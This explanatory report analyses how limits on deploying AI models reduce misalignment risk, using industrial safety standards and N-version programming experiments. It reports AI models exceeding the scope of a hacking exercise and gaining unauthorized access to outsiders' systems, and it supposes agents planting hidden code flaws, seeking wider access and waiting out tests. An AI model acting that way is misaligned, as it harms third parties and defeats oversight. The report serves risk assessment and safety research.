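# Crediting limits on the deployment and use of AI models as reductions in misalignment risk

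## What it means to credit a restriction with lower risk

AI companies often restrict how people and software can use a new model. A restriction is a limit on who uses a model, for what, with which tools, in how many copies or for how long. For example, a company may keep the model for its own staff, open it to a few customers before the rest, cut off its internet access, cap the number of copies that run at once or end each job after a set time. Crediting a restriction means lowering an estimate of the model's risk because the restriction is in place. The credit is the factor by which the estimate falls, so a credit of 2 halves the estimate and a credit of 1 leaves it unchanged.

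The risk here comes from misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tendency of an AI system to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. This can happen without anyone wanting it. In one experiment that the Safety Report describes, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place. Misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm, is a separate risk.

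Misalignment becomes more serious when a model can act as well as answer questions. An AI agent uses tools and works through a task with little or no human oversight. It can create files, run programs, browse the web or hand parts of the job to other agents. A developer can run many copies of one agent at once, each called an instance. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model, for example to write code or run experiments, whether or not outsiders have access to it.

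Failures of this kind range from trivial to grave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes mild cases, such as a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A worse case occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. Risk analysts worry most about catastrophe, and they call the routes to it pathways. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the eight pathways Anthropic works with. One is an agent planting a hidden flaw in code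 to help a future misaligned model.

### Risk as a product

Quantitative risk assessment estimates in numbers how likely bad outcomes are and how bad they would be. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts it with the qualitative kind, which ends in an adjective such as "small". An analyst cannot divide an adjective by two, so any credit in the sense used here needs a numerical estimate to work on. The simplest one is a product:

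risk = exposure × chance of harmful failure per unit of exposure × harm per failure

or, in symbols, R = N × p × h. Exposure is the amount of use during which the model could cause harm, counted in a stated unit such as tasks or instance-hours (one instance running for one hour). The right unit depends partly on whether harm can follow at any moment of operation or only on particular occasions, which reliability engineers call demands. The result, R, is an average loss over some period, usually a year. Paté-Cornell calls this definition of risk "simple but insufficient", because an average hides the extreme outcomes that a cautious decision-maker cares about most.

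Suppose an office agent carries out 2,000 tasks a year, each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful failure, and a failure costs $10 million. The expected loss is 2,000 × 1/100,000 × $10 million, or $200,000 a year. If the company limits the agent to 1,000 tasks a year, the expected loss falls to $100,000. Halving the number of tasks appears to halve the risk, so the restriction gets a credit of 2.

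The step looks automatic, but it needs an assumption: failures must be independent of one another and equally likely in every use.

The tasks may not be equally likely to go wrong. If the company drops the 1,000 dullest and keeps the 1,000 in which the agent can move money, most of the risk stays. Observed failure rates differ enormously between kinds of use. The nine runs out of 43 at AISI are about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) of security tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many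 kinds and found the same three, a fourth it already knew of, and nothing else as severe, a rate of one per 120 million. These figures cover different models and different sorts of misconduct, so they do not measure a single quantity. But they differ so much that an analyst can learn little from a cut in the number of tasks without knowing which tasks were cut.

A company cannot absorb a catastrophe several times a year, so the relevant measure is often the chance of at least one failure. This chance depends on whether failures are independent. If each of N tasks fails independently with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the office agent this is about 1.98% at 2,000 tasks and 1.00% at 1,000, so halving the number of tasks still roughly halves the risk. But if a fault present in every copy made either all tasks fail or none, the chance of at least one failure would be the same at 1,000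 tasks as at 2,000, and the restriction would earn no credit on this measure. Shared causes of failure are a well-known problem in engineering. Paté-Cornell gives the example of an earthquake, which shakes all parts of a building at once, and warns that the chance of failure may be much greater than an assumption of independence implies.

### Five kinds of restriction

How a developer makes a model available can substantially affect what Bengio and colleagues call "risk exposure". Five kinds of restriction affect it in different ways.

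Internal-only use gives the public no access to a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had a model more powerful than any it had released and did not plan to release it. A staged rollout gives outsiders access in stages. A developer might open an agent to fifty companies in the first month and to every subscriber in the fourth. Both measures reduce the number of users, which reduces the number of tasks.

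Limits on tools can lower exposure without reducing the number of tasks, because exposure counts only use in which the model could do harm. In the AISI exercise, the testers deliberately enabled internet access, which was their standard practice at the time but no longer is. Without it, the same 43 runs would have given the model far less opportunity to affect outsiders. But such a limit has to hold in practice. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The chance of such a lapse, called the restriction's leak probability, reduces the credit the restriction receives.

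A cap on instances limits how much the model does at once. For example, a company might let no more than 200 copies of a coding agent run at the same time. A limit on task length restricts how long each copy works. The company might stop every session after thirty minutes and delete the agent's notes, so that the next session starts from nothing. Neither limit necessarily reduces the total amount of work. Two hundred copies running day and night can complete more tasks than a thousand copies running for an hour, and a company can split one long job into twenty short ones. If the total doesn't fall, the credit depends on whether harm requires many copies running together or a long uninterrupted stretch of work.

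### Restriction, training and monitoring

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of human control over AI: the system has the capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has or can gain the opportunity. A restriction limits the opportunity, while alignment training aims to reduce the propensity by changing the model itself. Monitoring changes neither and is meant to detect a harmful act in time to stop it or undo the damage.

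A bank that uses an agent to maintain its software can restrict the agent by denying it any connection to the customer database, which removes a whole class of occasions for harm. If the developer instead retrains the model so that it no longer deletes records without asking, the occasions remain but the model behaves better on them. If a second program reads the agent's commands and halts the suspicious ones, the agent may still try to delete records, but fewer attempts succeed. In the basic equation, the restriction lowers N and the training lowers p. Monitoring lowers h if it limits the damage after a failure, or p if it blocks the act before any harm follows.

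Keeping the three separate prevents double counting. If an analyst measures the failure rate of an agent that already lacks database access, the resulting value of p already includes the effect of the restriction, so the analyst cannot credit the restriction again. Developers do not always separate their safeguards this way. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts sandboxing, which cuts a model off from outside systems, under the same heading as reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that block individual acts, and the company classes all three as "blocking interventions". For the purpose of credit, sandboxing is a restriction and the other two are monitoring.

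### Who claims credit, and why

Developers make most of these claims because they decide whether and how to release a model and must justify that decision. Some publish risk reports. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, and in August 2026 it raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported. A developer may also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Restrictions help define that setting, so an argument about an agent with fifty customers and no internet access does not apply to the same agent with a million customers and a web browser.

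Restrictions also cost money, because they turn away customers and slow down work. Bengio and colleagues warn that deployers may face pressure to cut back on expensive safeguards, including limits on permissions and access. A developer therefore has a motive to claim as much credit as it can for each limit it accepts, which is one reason for outsiders to check the figures.

How much outside reviewers can check depends on what the developer shows them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusual access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"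 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only a report can test the reasoning behind a credit but cannot recount the tasks.

Regulators are the third audience. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, require companies to share information about risks in some cases. An official who reads that a model is low-risk because few people use it has to judge whether low use supports that conclusion.

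Some critics doubt that multiplying expert guesses can support risk estimates for AI the way component data support them for nuclear plants. Paté-Cornell recounts that the first analysts of nuclear power plants could draw on experience with similar parts in the US Navy's submarine reactors. Most factors in an AI estimate are judgments, and the formula may omit something large enough to change the answer. Defenders reply that giving even rough numbers forces analysts to write down their assumptions, so a reviewer can find the exact point of disagreement.

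### An illustrative case

Suppose a developer's agent would carry out 1,000,000 tasks a year without restrictions and 100,000 with them. All numbers in this example, here and wherever it reappears, are invented for illustration.

The basic equation gives the credit as 1,000,000 × p × h divided by 100,000 × p × h, which is 10. The chance of failure, p, and the harm per failure, h, cancel if the restriction leaves both unchanged, so the developer can claim a tenfold credit without knowing either number. This is useful when both are mostly guesswork, but someone still has to show that they are unchanged. If the 900,000 lost tasks were mainly requests to summarize documents, while the remaining 100,000 include work on the code that trains the developer's next model, the average task is now more dangerous. The risk has then fallen by less than a factor of ten, and perhaps by very little.

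## Choosing the unit in which exposure is counted

The tenfold credit in the illustrative case comes from counting tasks. An analyst who counted hours of operation or dangerous occasions could reach a very different figure for the same restriction. Engineers who design safety equipment for chemical plants and cars routinely face this choice of unit, and some of their rules for making it are meant to stop analysts from claiming too much credit.

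### Demands and hours in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe. One such system might consist of a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. According to *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a guide from the industrial controls maker Omron, such a system has no influence on the equipment until a demand occurs, which here means a rise in pressure. Other safety systems work constantly, for example by holding a reactor at a safe temperature.

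The standard sorts safety systems into three modes. In low-demand mode, demands come at most once a year. In high-demand mode, they come more often. In continuous mode, the system keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, so a failure can cause harm at any moment.

Low-demand systems are rated by their average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the system will not work when a demand arrives. Continuous systems are rated by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). IEC 61508 also uses PFH for high-demand systems, while IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, allows either measure.

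The two are closely related. A valve that has stuck shut gives no sign of it until a demand or a test. Suppose that such hidden failures arise at a constant rate of λ per hour and that staff test the valve every τ hours. At a time t after a test, the chance that the valve has already failed is about λt. This chance climbs from zero to λτ over the interval, so its average is half of λτ:

PFD ≈ λτ/2 and PFH ≈ λ

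Both formulas apply to a single channel, meaning a system with no backup. Testing twice as often halves the PFD but doesn't change the PFH.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through the example of a system that releases gas from a drum to a flare. Its sensor, computer and valve together have 4.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, a hypothetical figure but close to real ones. The standards grade systems from level 1 to level 4, each ten times as strict as the one below. The table applies both measures to this system. The first row adds a yearly test interval to those in the whitepaper.

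| Time between tests | PFD | Level by PFD | PFH | Level by PFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 hours (one year) | 0.018 | 1 | 0.0000041 | 1 |
| 2,439 hours | 0.005 | 2 | 0.0000041 | 1 |
| 244 hours | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.0000041 | 1 |

With a test every ten days, the same hardware reaches level 3 by one measure and level 1 by the other. The mode also affects the design, because IEC 61511 requires a level 2 system to keep working after one hardware fault in high-demand mode but not in low-demand mode. Intertek (2026), a certification company, warns that certifying a device for one mode may limit where customers can use it. Evidence about AI has the same limitation, since an analyst cannot infer how often an agent fails per hour of unattended work from its failure rate per short task.

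The credit for reducing demands also depends on the choice of measure. With PFD, an analyst estimates harmful events per year by multiplying demands per year by PFD, so a tenfold cut in demands gets a credit of 10. With PFH, the number of demands does not enter the calculation, so the same cut gets a credit of 1.

The frequency of demands determines which answer is closer. With yearly tests, the flare system breaks about 0.036 times a year, or once in 28 years. At 20 demands a year, the PFD calculation gives 20 × 0.018, or 0.36 harmful events a year, which is ten times the breakdown rate. This cannot be right if staff repair the system after the first harmful event. Analog Devices, a chip maker, states the general limit that harmful events cannot occur more often than hidden dangerous failures.

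If demands arrive at random at a rate D, and the first demand after a breakdown does the harm, the rate of harmful events is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

With yearly tests, cutting demands from 200 a year to 20 earns a credit of only 1.05. Cutting them from 20 to 2 earns 1.7, and from 2 to 0.2 earns 6.1. A tenfold cut earns close to the full credit of 10 only when demands are already rare compared with tests.

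The same ceiling can apply to restrictions on a heavily used AI model. Suppose the agent in the illustrative case has a hidden fault that one task in 1,000 triggers, and the developer withdraws the agent after the first harmful failure. That failure comes after about nine hours on average at 1,000,000 tasks a year, and after about four days at 100,000. Cutting use by 90% delays the failure but almost certainly does not prevent it.

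### Time at risk in chemical plants

Chemical engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of an initiating event, such as a pump failure, by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. Some analysts also multiply by a fraction for an enabling condition, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines as a condition that does not cause the accident but must be present for it to happen. The most common enabling condition is time at risk, the share of the year in which the accident is possible.

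Crediting a restriction by how much it reduces time at risk can overstate its benefit if a failure can go unnoticed until the risky period begins. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes a chemical reaction that takes eight hours per batch and runs out of control if cooling is missing during a critical two-hour period. If the plant makes 400 batches a year, the critical periods add up to 800 hours, or 9% of the year, which would suggest a credit of 11. The paper includes the equation for this calculation with an instruction not to use it. The cooling pump can fail at any hour, and if nobody notices, the cooling is already missing when the next critical period starts. Nearly every pump failure then leads to an accident, so the credit is close to 1.

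AIChE therefore lets an analyst claim credit for time at risk only if failures are obvious when they happen or if the plant reliably finds and repairs hidden ones before the risky period begins. Checking the cooling water before each critical period would restore the credit.

An AI model might spend only 9% of its working time on dangerous tasks, but if training has given it a harmful tendency, it has that tendency the rest of the time too, and still has it when the dangerous work starts. The low percentage should be credited as a time-at-risk factor only if checks during the safe work would expose the tendency and the developer would act on the result.

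Analysts sometimes lower a risk estimate because workers are rarely near the equipment. Bridges and colleagues allow no such credit if an alarm sends workers to the spot, because the dangerous state is then what brings them there. In one accident they mention, the people present included two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers who had gathered at shift change to work on the problem. Similarly, a company may normally keep its AI agent away from live servers, then grant it full access during an outage because the engineers need help. The agent's average access over the year is tiny, but it has full access when a mistake would do the most damage.

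For this reason, AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* describes suitable conditions as independent of the rest of the event sequence. It also warns that a yearly average can hide "peak risk", the high danger during a short operating period.

Engineers disagree about whether these factors are worth using. AIChE argues that they give a better estimate and remove needless caution. Bridges and Dowell, who helped originate LOPA, opposed AIChE's guidebook on the subject and were overruled. They object that plants test their safeguards regularly but almost never check whether an enabling condition still holds. Their firm reviewed about 200 scenarios for a large client and found that the client had applied time at risk incorrectly essentially every time. The client had turned to such factors because it could not meet its own risk targets without them. This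 evidence comes from one company, reviewed by well-known critics of the practice, but an AI developer that needs a low risk estimate to release a model is under similar pressure.

### Exposure classes in cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, makes exposure one of three ratings, alongside severity and controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid the harm). Exposure is the chance that a vehicle is in a situation where a fault could hurt someone. The consultancy Kugler Maag stresses that exposure is separate from how often the fault occurs. ISO (2018) sets five classes, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 ("high probability"), and each step from E1 to E4 is a tenfold increase in exposure.

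Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces the standard's examples. Most drivers meet an E1 situation less than once a year and an E2 situation a few times a year. An average driver meets an E3 situation at least monthly and an E4 situation on almost every drive. In the more serious cases, lowering exposure by one class also lowers the required safety level by one. Krisper says dropping from the strictest level to the next can halve the development effort, so a carmaker has good reason to look for a lower exposure class.

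Exposure can be rated by frequency or by duration, and Krisper notes that switching between the two can change the score entirely. Kugler Maag recommends rating by frequency when a fault matters only on particular occasions, as with an airbag that fails in a crash, and by duration when a fault has an immediate effect, as with headlights that go out at night. But many situations fit either description. A commuter may cross a railway line on every drive and spend less than 1% of the driving time on the crossing, so the situation is very common by frequency and rare by duration.

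ISO also forbids analysts from dividing situations so finely that the exposure class falls. For example, "wet road" could become "wet road at night", "wet road on a bend" and "wet road in heavy traffic", each rarer than the original, although cars drive in the rain as much as before. An AI developer could similarly divide "edits the training code" into twenty kinds of edit and declare each one rare. ISO also requires analysts to choose the higher class when they have reasonable doubt.

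ISO also rejects the argument that exposure is low because only some vehicles have the part. ISO uses exposure to decide how safe the part must be in a car that has it, and that does not depend on how many other cars have it. For the same reason, a developer cannot claim that each use of an AI model is safe because few people use it. A developer may still take credit for giving the model to few customers when estimating total expected harm across all of them.

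Averages can misstate how often a particular vehicle faces a given situation. The US Federal Transit Administration points out that driving on a steep hill may be rare for cars in general but routine for a bus whose route includes one. Its study used national averages because it covered no particular route. A risk estimate for an AI model covers a particular deployment, so the analyst can count what the model does there.

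### Units for AI

An analyst can count exposure in at least five units: tokens, tasks, instance-hours, calendar time and high-stakes opportunities. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. A high-stakes opportunity is a use in which a misaligned act could contribute to catastrophic harm.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 unrestricted tasks in the illustrative case are high-stakes, because the agent works on code that trains the developer's next model. The other 999,000 are routine chats. The restrictions cut the chats by about 90%, to 99,000, but don't reduce the high-stakes tasks. For this comparison only, also suppose that a chat takes two minutes and 2,000 tokens, and that a high-stakes task takes ten hours and a million tokens.

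| Unit | Without restrictions | With restrictions | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Instance-hours | 43,300 | 13,300 | 3.3 |
| Tokens | 3.0 billion | 1.2 billion | 2.5 |
| Calendar time | 1 year | 1 year | 1 |
| High-stakes opportunities | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The credit ranges from 10 to nothing, depending on the unit. To choose between these figures, the analyst has to estimate where the harm comes from. Let s be the share of the original expected harm that comes from the high-stakes tasks. The restrictions leave this share alone and reduce the rest to about a tenth, so

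credit = 1 / [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)]

If the high-stakes tasks' share of the expected harm, s, is 95%, the credit is 1.05. If s is 50%, the credit is 1.8. The credit exceeds 9 only if s is about 1% or less. For catastrophic harm, s is likely to be close to 1, because low-stakes tasks such as summarizing a document offer few ways to cause a catastrophe.

Each unit suits some failures better than others. Tokens suit errors that can happen anywhere in a long output, such as a wrong digit in a table, and they are convenient because developers record them precisely, often for billing. But an agent can delete a database with a ten-token command, and a wordier model uses more tokens without becoming more dangerous.

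Counting tasks suits failures that happen once per assignment, such as an agent misunderstanding what its user has authorized. But a task count mixes dull and dangerous work, and it depends on where the developer decides one task ends and the next begins. Splitting or merging jobs changes the count even though the agent does the same work.

Instance-hours are the closest match to failures per hour. They suit an agent that runs unattended and could take a wrong action at any moment, such as one that looks after a company's servers. They become unreliable when the speed of work changes, because an agent on faster chips may do twice as much in an hour. The total is also about the same for one copy running for six weeks as for a thousand copies running for an hour, although the two offer quite different opportunities for harm.

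Calendar time is a good unit for harm that can occur without further use of the model. If an agent plants a flaw in software, an attacker can exploit it on any day until someone removes it, even if the agent has been shut down. Calendar time is a poor unit for other failures because it counts a year-long trial with fifty users the same as a year of use by fifty million.

High-stakes opportunities are the nearest equivalent of demands and the best unit for most pathways to catastrophe. They are also the hardest to count, because someone has to decide which uses qualify. In Anthropic's four security-test incidents, a count based on the model's instructions would have missed the accidental internet connection and recorded no opportunities to harm outsiders. The count also depends on the model, because a more capable successor may be able to do serious damage in tasks that were harmless when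 its predecessor did them. Reusing last year's classification may therefore undercount the opportunities.

ISO's rule about doubtful cases needs some care here because a credit is a ratio. When the analyst is unsure whether a task is high-stakes, the cautious choice is to count it if it remains under the restriction and to leave it out if the restriction has removed it, since counting a removed task would make the reduction look larger.

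### Limits of the comparison with hardware

People have been trying to apply safety levels to AI for several years. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) observes that the levels have numerical failure rates, but that choosing the right level for a system is harder to quantify. For AI models, the failure rates are uncertain too.

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because industry has used many similar valves for many years. But Bridges and colleagues say that any value in a LOPA is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and some of the data they cite are much less certain than that. For catastrophic failure of a flame detector, the 90% range runs from about 0.0005 to 15 failures a year. A new AI model has no such history. A million copies of it are still a single design, and a period without failures supports only a limited claim about the future. A credit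 for restricting the model's use avoids part of this problem, as long as the restriction leaves the failure rate unchanged.

A protection device also has no influence over when it fails. The formula λτ/2 assumes that failures are equally likely at every moment between tests. A model that recognizes tests and waits for a good opportunity would violate this assumption.

The third difference is that demands on a safety valve come from the plant, whereas an AI agent can create its own. It may start another program, hand work to other agents or ask an employee for wider access, and any of these can produce a high-stakes opportunity that nobody planned. AIChE's condition that the risky state be independent of the rest of the sequence then no longer holds. Exposure can exceed the number of assigned tasks, so the analyst should count opportunities from records of what the agents did. If the agents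 in the illustrative case turned 500 routine tasks into high-stakes ones, there would be 1,500 opportunities, and an estimate based on assigned work would miss a third of them.

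## Deciding whether failures are independent or shared across uses

Once an analyst has chosen a unit and counted the exposure, the credit still depends on whether failures in different uses are independent or come from a flaw that every copy of the model shares.

### Independent failures

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that tasks are independent. Each task ends safely with probability 1 − p, so multiplying across N tasks gives a probability of (1 − p)^N that all end safely. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

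When the chance of failure per use, p, is small, the chance of at least one failure in N independent uses is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. If Np is also small, this chance is close to Np, so risk is roughly proportional to the number of uses.

A limit on use earns the full credit only if failures are independent and also rare over the whole period. If the expected number of failures, Np, is 10, at least one failure is almost certain. Cutting use tenfold still leaves a 63% chance of at least one, so the credit is only 1.6 instead of 10.

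If tasks have different failure probabilities, the analyst uses the sum of those probabilities in place of Np. The credit then depends on how much of that sum the restriction removes.

### One unknown failure rate for every task

The formula treats p as a known number. Nobody knows it for a new model, and whatever its value, it applies to every task, because every task runs on the same model. An analyst can represent this by listing possible values of p, giving each a weight and averaging over them. With E for the average:

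chance of at least one failure = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

For any single value of p, the tasks still fail independently. They are linked because the analyst doesn't know p. A failure in the first task would be evidence that p is high, and would raise the estimated chance of failure for all the others.

Suppose an analyst thinks p is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million. The table shows the effect of reducing use from 1,000,000 tasks to 100,000 for each value of p.

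| Possible value of p | Chance of failure at 1,000,000 tasks | Chance of failure at 100,000 tasks | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 0.10% | 10.0 |
| Average of the three | 55% | 37% | 1.5 |

The overall credit is 1.5, far below the average of the three credits, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that p is high, and in that case the cut achieves nothing. The cut works well only if p is low, when there is little risk to remove. If p were known and gave the same 55% risk at full use, the credit would be 7.2.

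Uncertainty about a shared p can never make the credit larger than it would be for a known p with the same starting risk. For each possible p, a tenfold cut in use changes the chance of a year without a failure to the tenth root of what it was at full use. The tenth root is a concave function (its graph bends downward), so the average of several tenth roots is never more than the tenth root of the average. The overall chance of a safe year after the cut is therefore at most what the known p would give, and the remaining risk is at least as large.

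### The elasticity of risk

Economists use elasticity for the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. The elasticity of risk to exposure is

ε = (N / R) × (dR / dN)

where R is here the chance of at least one harmful failure. An elasticity of 1 means that risk falls in step with use, and an elasticity of 0 means that it does not respond. If ε stayed constant, a tenfold cut would earn a credit of 10^ε, so an elasticity of 0.5 would give about 3.2.

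For independent failures, the elasticity is Np / (e^(Np) − 1), which is near 1 when Np is small.

For a shared fault, let f be the probability that the model has the fault at all, and let m be the number of times it would be expected to fire during the period if it exists. Then

R ≈ f × (1 − e^(−m)) and ε ≈ m / (e^m − 1)

The probability f cancels out of the elasticity, so the credit for using the model less depends only on m, however unlikely the fault is. The elasticity is 0.95 when m is 0.1, 0.58 when m is 1, and 0.0005 when m is 10, so it is near 0 for a fault that would show up many times anyway.

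### Two faults in the illustrative case

Consider two ways in which the agent in the illustrative case, cut from 1,000,000 tasks a year to 100,000, might cause a catastrophe.

Type A failures are independent, with probability p = 1 in 100 million per task. At full use, the expected number of failures is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is 1.0%. The restrictions lower that chance to 0.10%, so their credit is almost exactly 10.

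Type B is a shared fault. There is a 1% chance that training has left a flaw in the model, and if it has, the flaw causes a harmful failure in one task out of 1,000. A flawed model would fail about 1,000 times at full use and about 100 times under the restrictions, so at least one failure is practically certain in either case. The risk is therefore 1.0% both before and after the restrictions, and the credit is 1.

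Stricter caps eventually help, but only once they are very strict.

| Tasks a year | Risk from type A | Expected firings of type B, if the flaw exists | Risk from type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.10% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010% | 1 | 0.63% |
| 100 | 0.00010% | 0.1 | 0.095% |

The type B risk barely falls until the expected number of firings drops to about one. The developer has to cut use by 99.9% to reach that point, and the credit is then only a factor of 1.6. The next tenfold cut in use reduces the risk by a further factor of 6.6.

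These figures measure the chance of at least one failure. The expected number of failures falls tenfold for both types. For type B, the shared fault, it falls from 10 to 1, because a 1% chance of 1,000 failures becomes a 1% chance of 100. If the damage from each failure added up, as with wrong payments to customers, a credit of 10 would be correct for type B too. For a catastrophe, where the first failure does most of the damage, the chance of at least one failure is the better measure.

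A real estimate will usually include both types of failure, so the earlier formula for a restriction that leaves a share s of the risk untouched applies again. Even if the shared fault accounts for only a tenth of the starting risk, the credit drops from 10 to 5.3. Anyone claiming a credit close to 10 has to show that shared faults make up a very small part of the total risk.

### What engineers learned from backup systems

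Engineers first ran into shared faults when they installed backups. If one cooling pump fails to start on 1% of occasions, two pumps should both fail only once in 10,000, provided that they fail independently. They often don't, because they may share a power supply, a design flaw or a careless maintenance crew. The beta-factor model allows for this with a single number, β, the share of each pump's failures that come from causes that disable all the pumps together. For two pumps,

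chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 1% and β = 5%, the result is 0.059%, about six times the figure under independence, and most of it comes from the shared term, βp. A third pump would shrink the other term to almost nothing but leave βp unchanged, because extra pumps can't remove a shared cause. In the same way, giving a model fewer tasks can't remove a flaw in the model.

Software raised a harder version of the problem, because a backup copy of a program is identical to the original and repeats its mistakes. Some engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

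Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that would be true. They doubted that a single correlation figure could describe joint failures, since some inputs are harder than others. Their model therefore gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of all possible programs that would get it wrong. Two programs written separately both fail on a randomly chosen input with probability

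E[θ²] = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Even when average difficulty is low, the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. The variance is then zero, and only the first term remains.

Eckhardt and Lee use coins to illustrate how shared conditions make failures coincide more often than independence predicts. Two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and an experimenter picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of trials. The true figure is 26%, because both coins are tossed under the same condition. Even a small variation in failure probability can matter a great deal when the reliability target is strict. In another example, which uses assumed difficulties, the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000. A designer who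 assumes independence would use five programs to get the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, but 17 are needed.

Eckhardt and Lee compare many programs on one input, whereas a restriction on AI concerns one model on many inputs. A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, shows that the choice of input and the choice of program play symmetric roles in the mathematics. The analyst can therefore replace the difficulty of an input with the failure rate p of an AI model, which varies across the models that training might have produced. By the averaging over an unknown p described above, the chance that two randomly chosen tasks both fail is (average p)² plus the variance of p. Failures in different tasks are more strongly linked when training could plausibly have produced a wider range of failure rates.

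### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students write 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version then had to pass 200 random tests. The set of tests differed for each version so that testing would not remove the same common mistakes from all of them.

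Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and the other 21 were each right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more versions failed.

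About half of the faults appeared in more than one version, including versions from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This method is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. The four had not talked to each other, but the problem made this an easy mistake to make.

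Proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some critics of misstating what they had done. The experiment was limited because it used one short program and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions.

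Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and asked each for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

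Changing the vendor or the language often made no difference. When two versions came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Diversity still had some value, since the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues let groups of three versions vote.

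### Why copies of one model are more alike

The students had different teachers, habits and gaps in their knowledge. Two copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so any flaw in the weights is in both copies. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language once, so they did not measure how alike repeated runs of one model are. But if models from competing companies make the same mistake on the same inputs, an analyst has little reason to expect more variety from copies of a single model.

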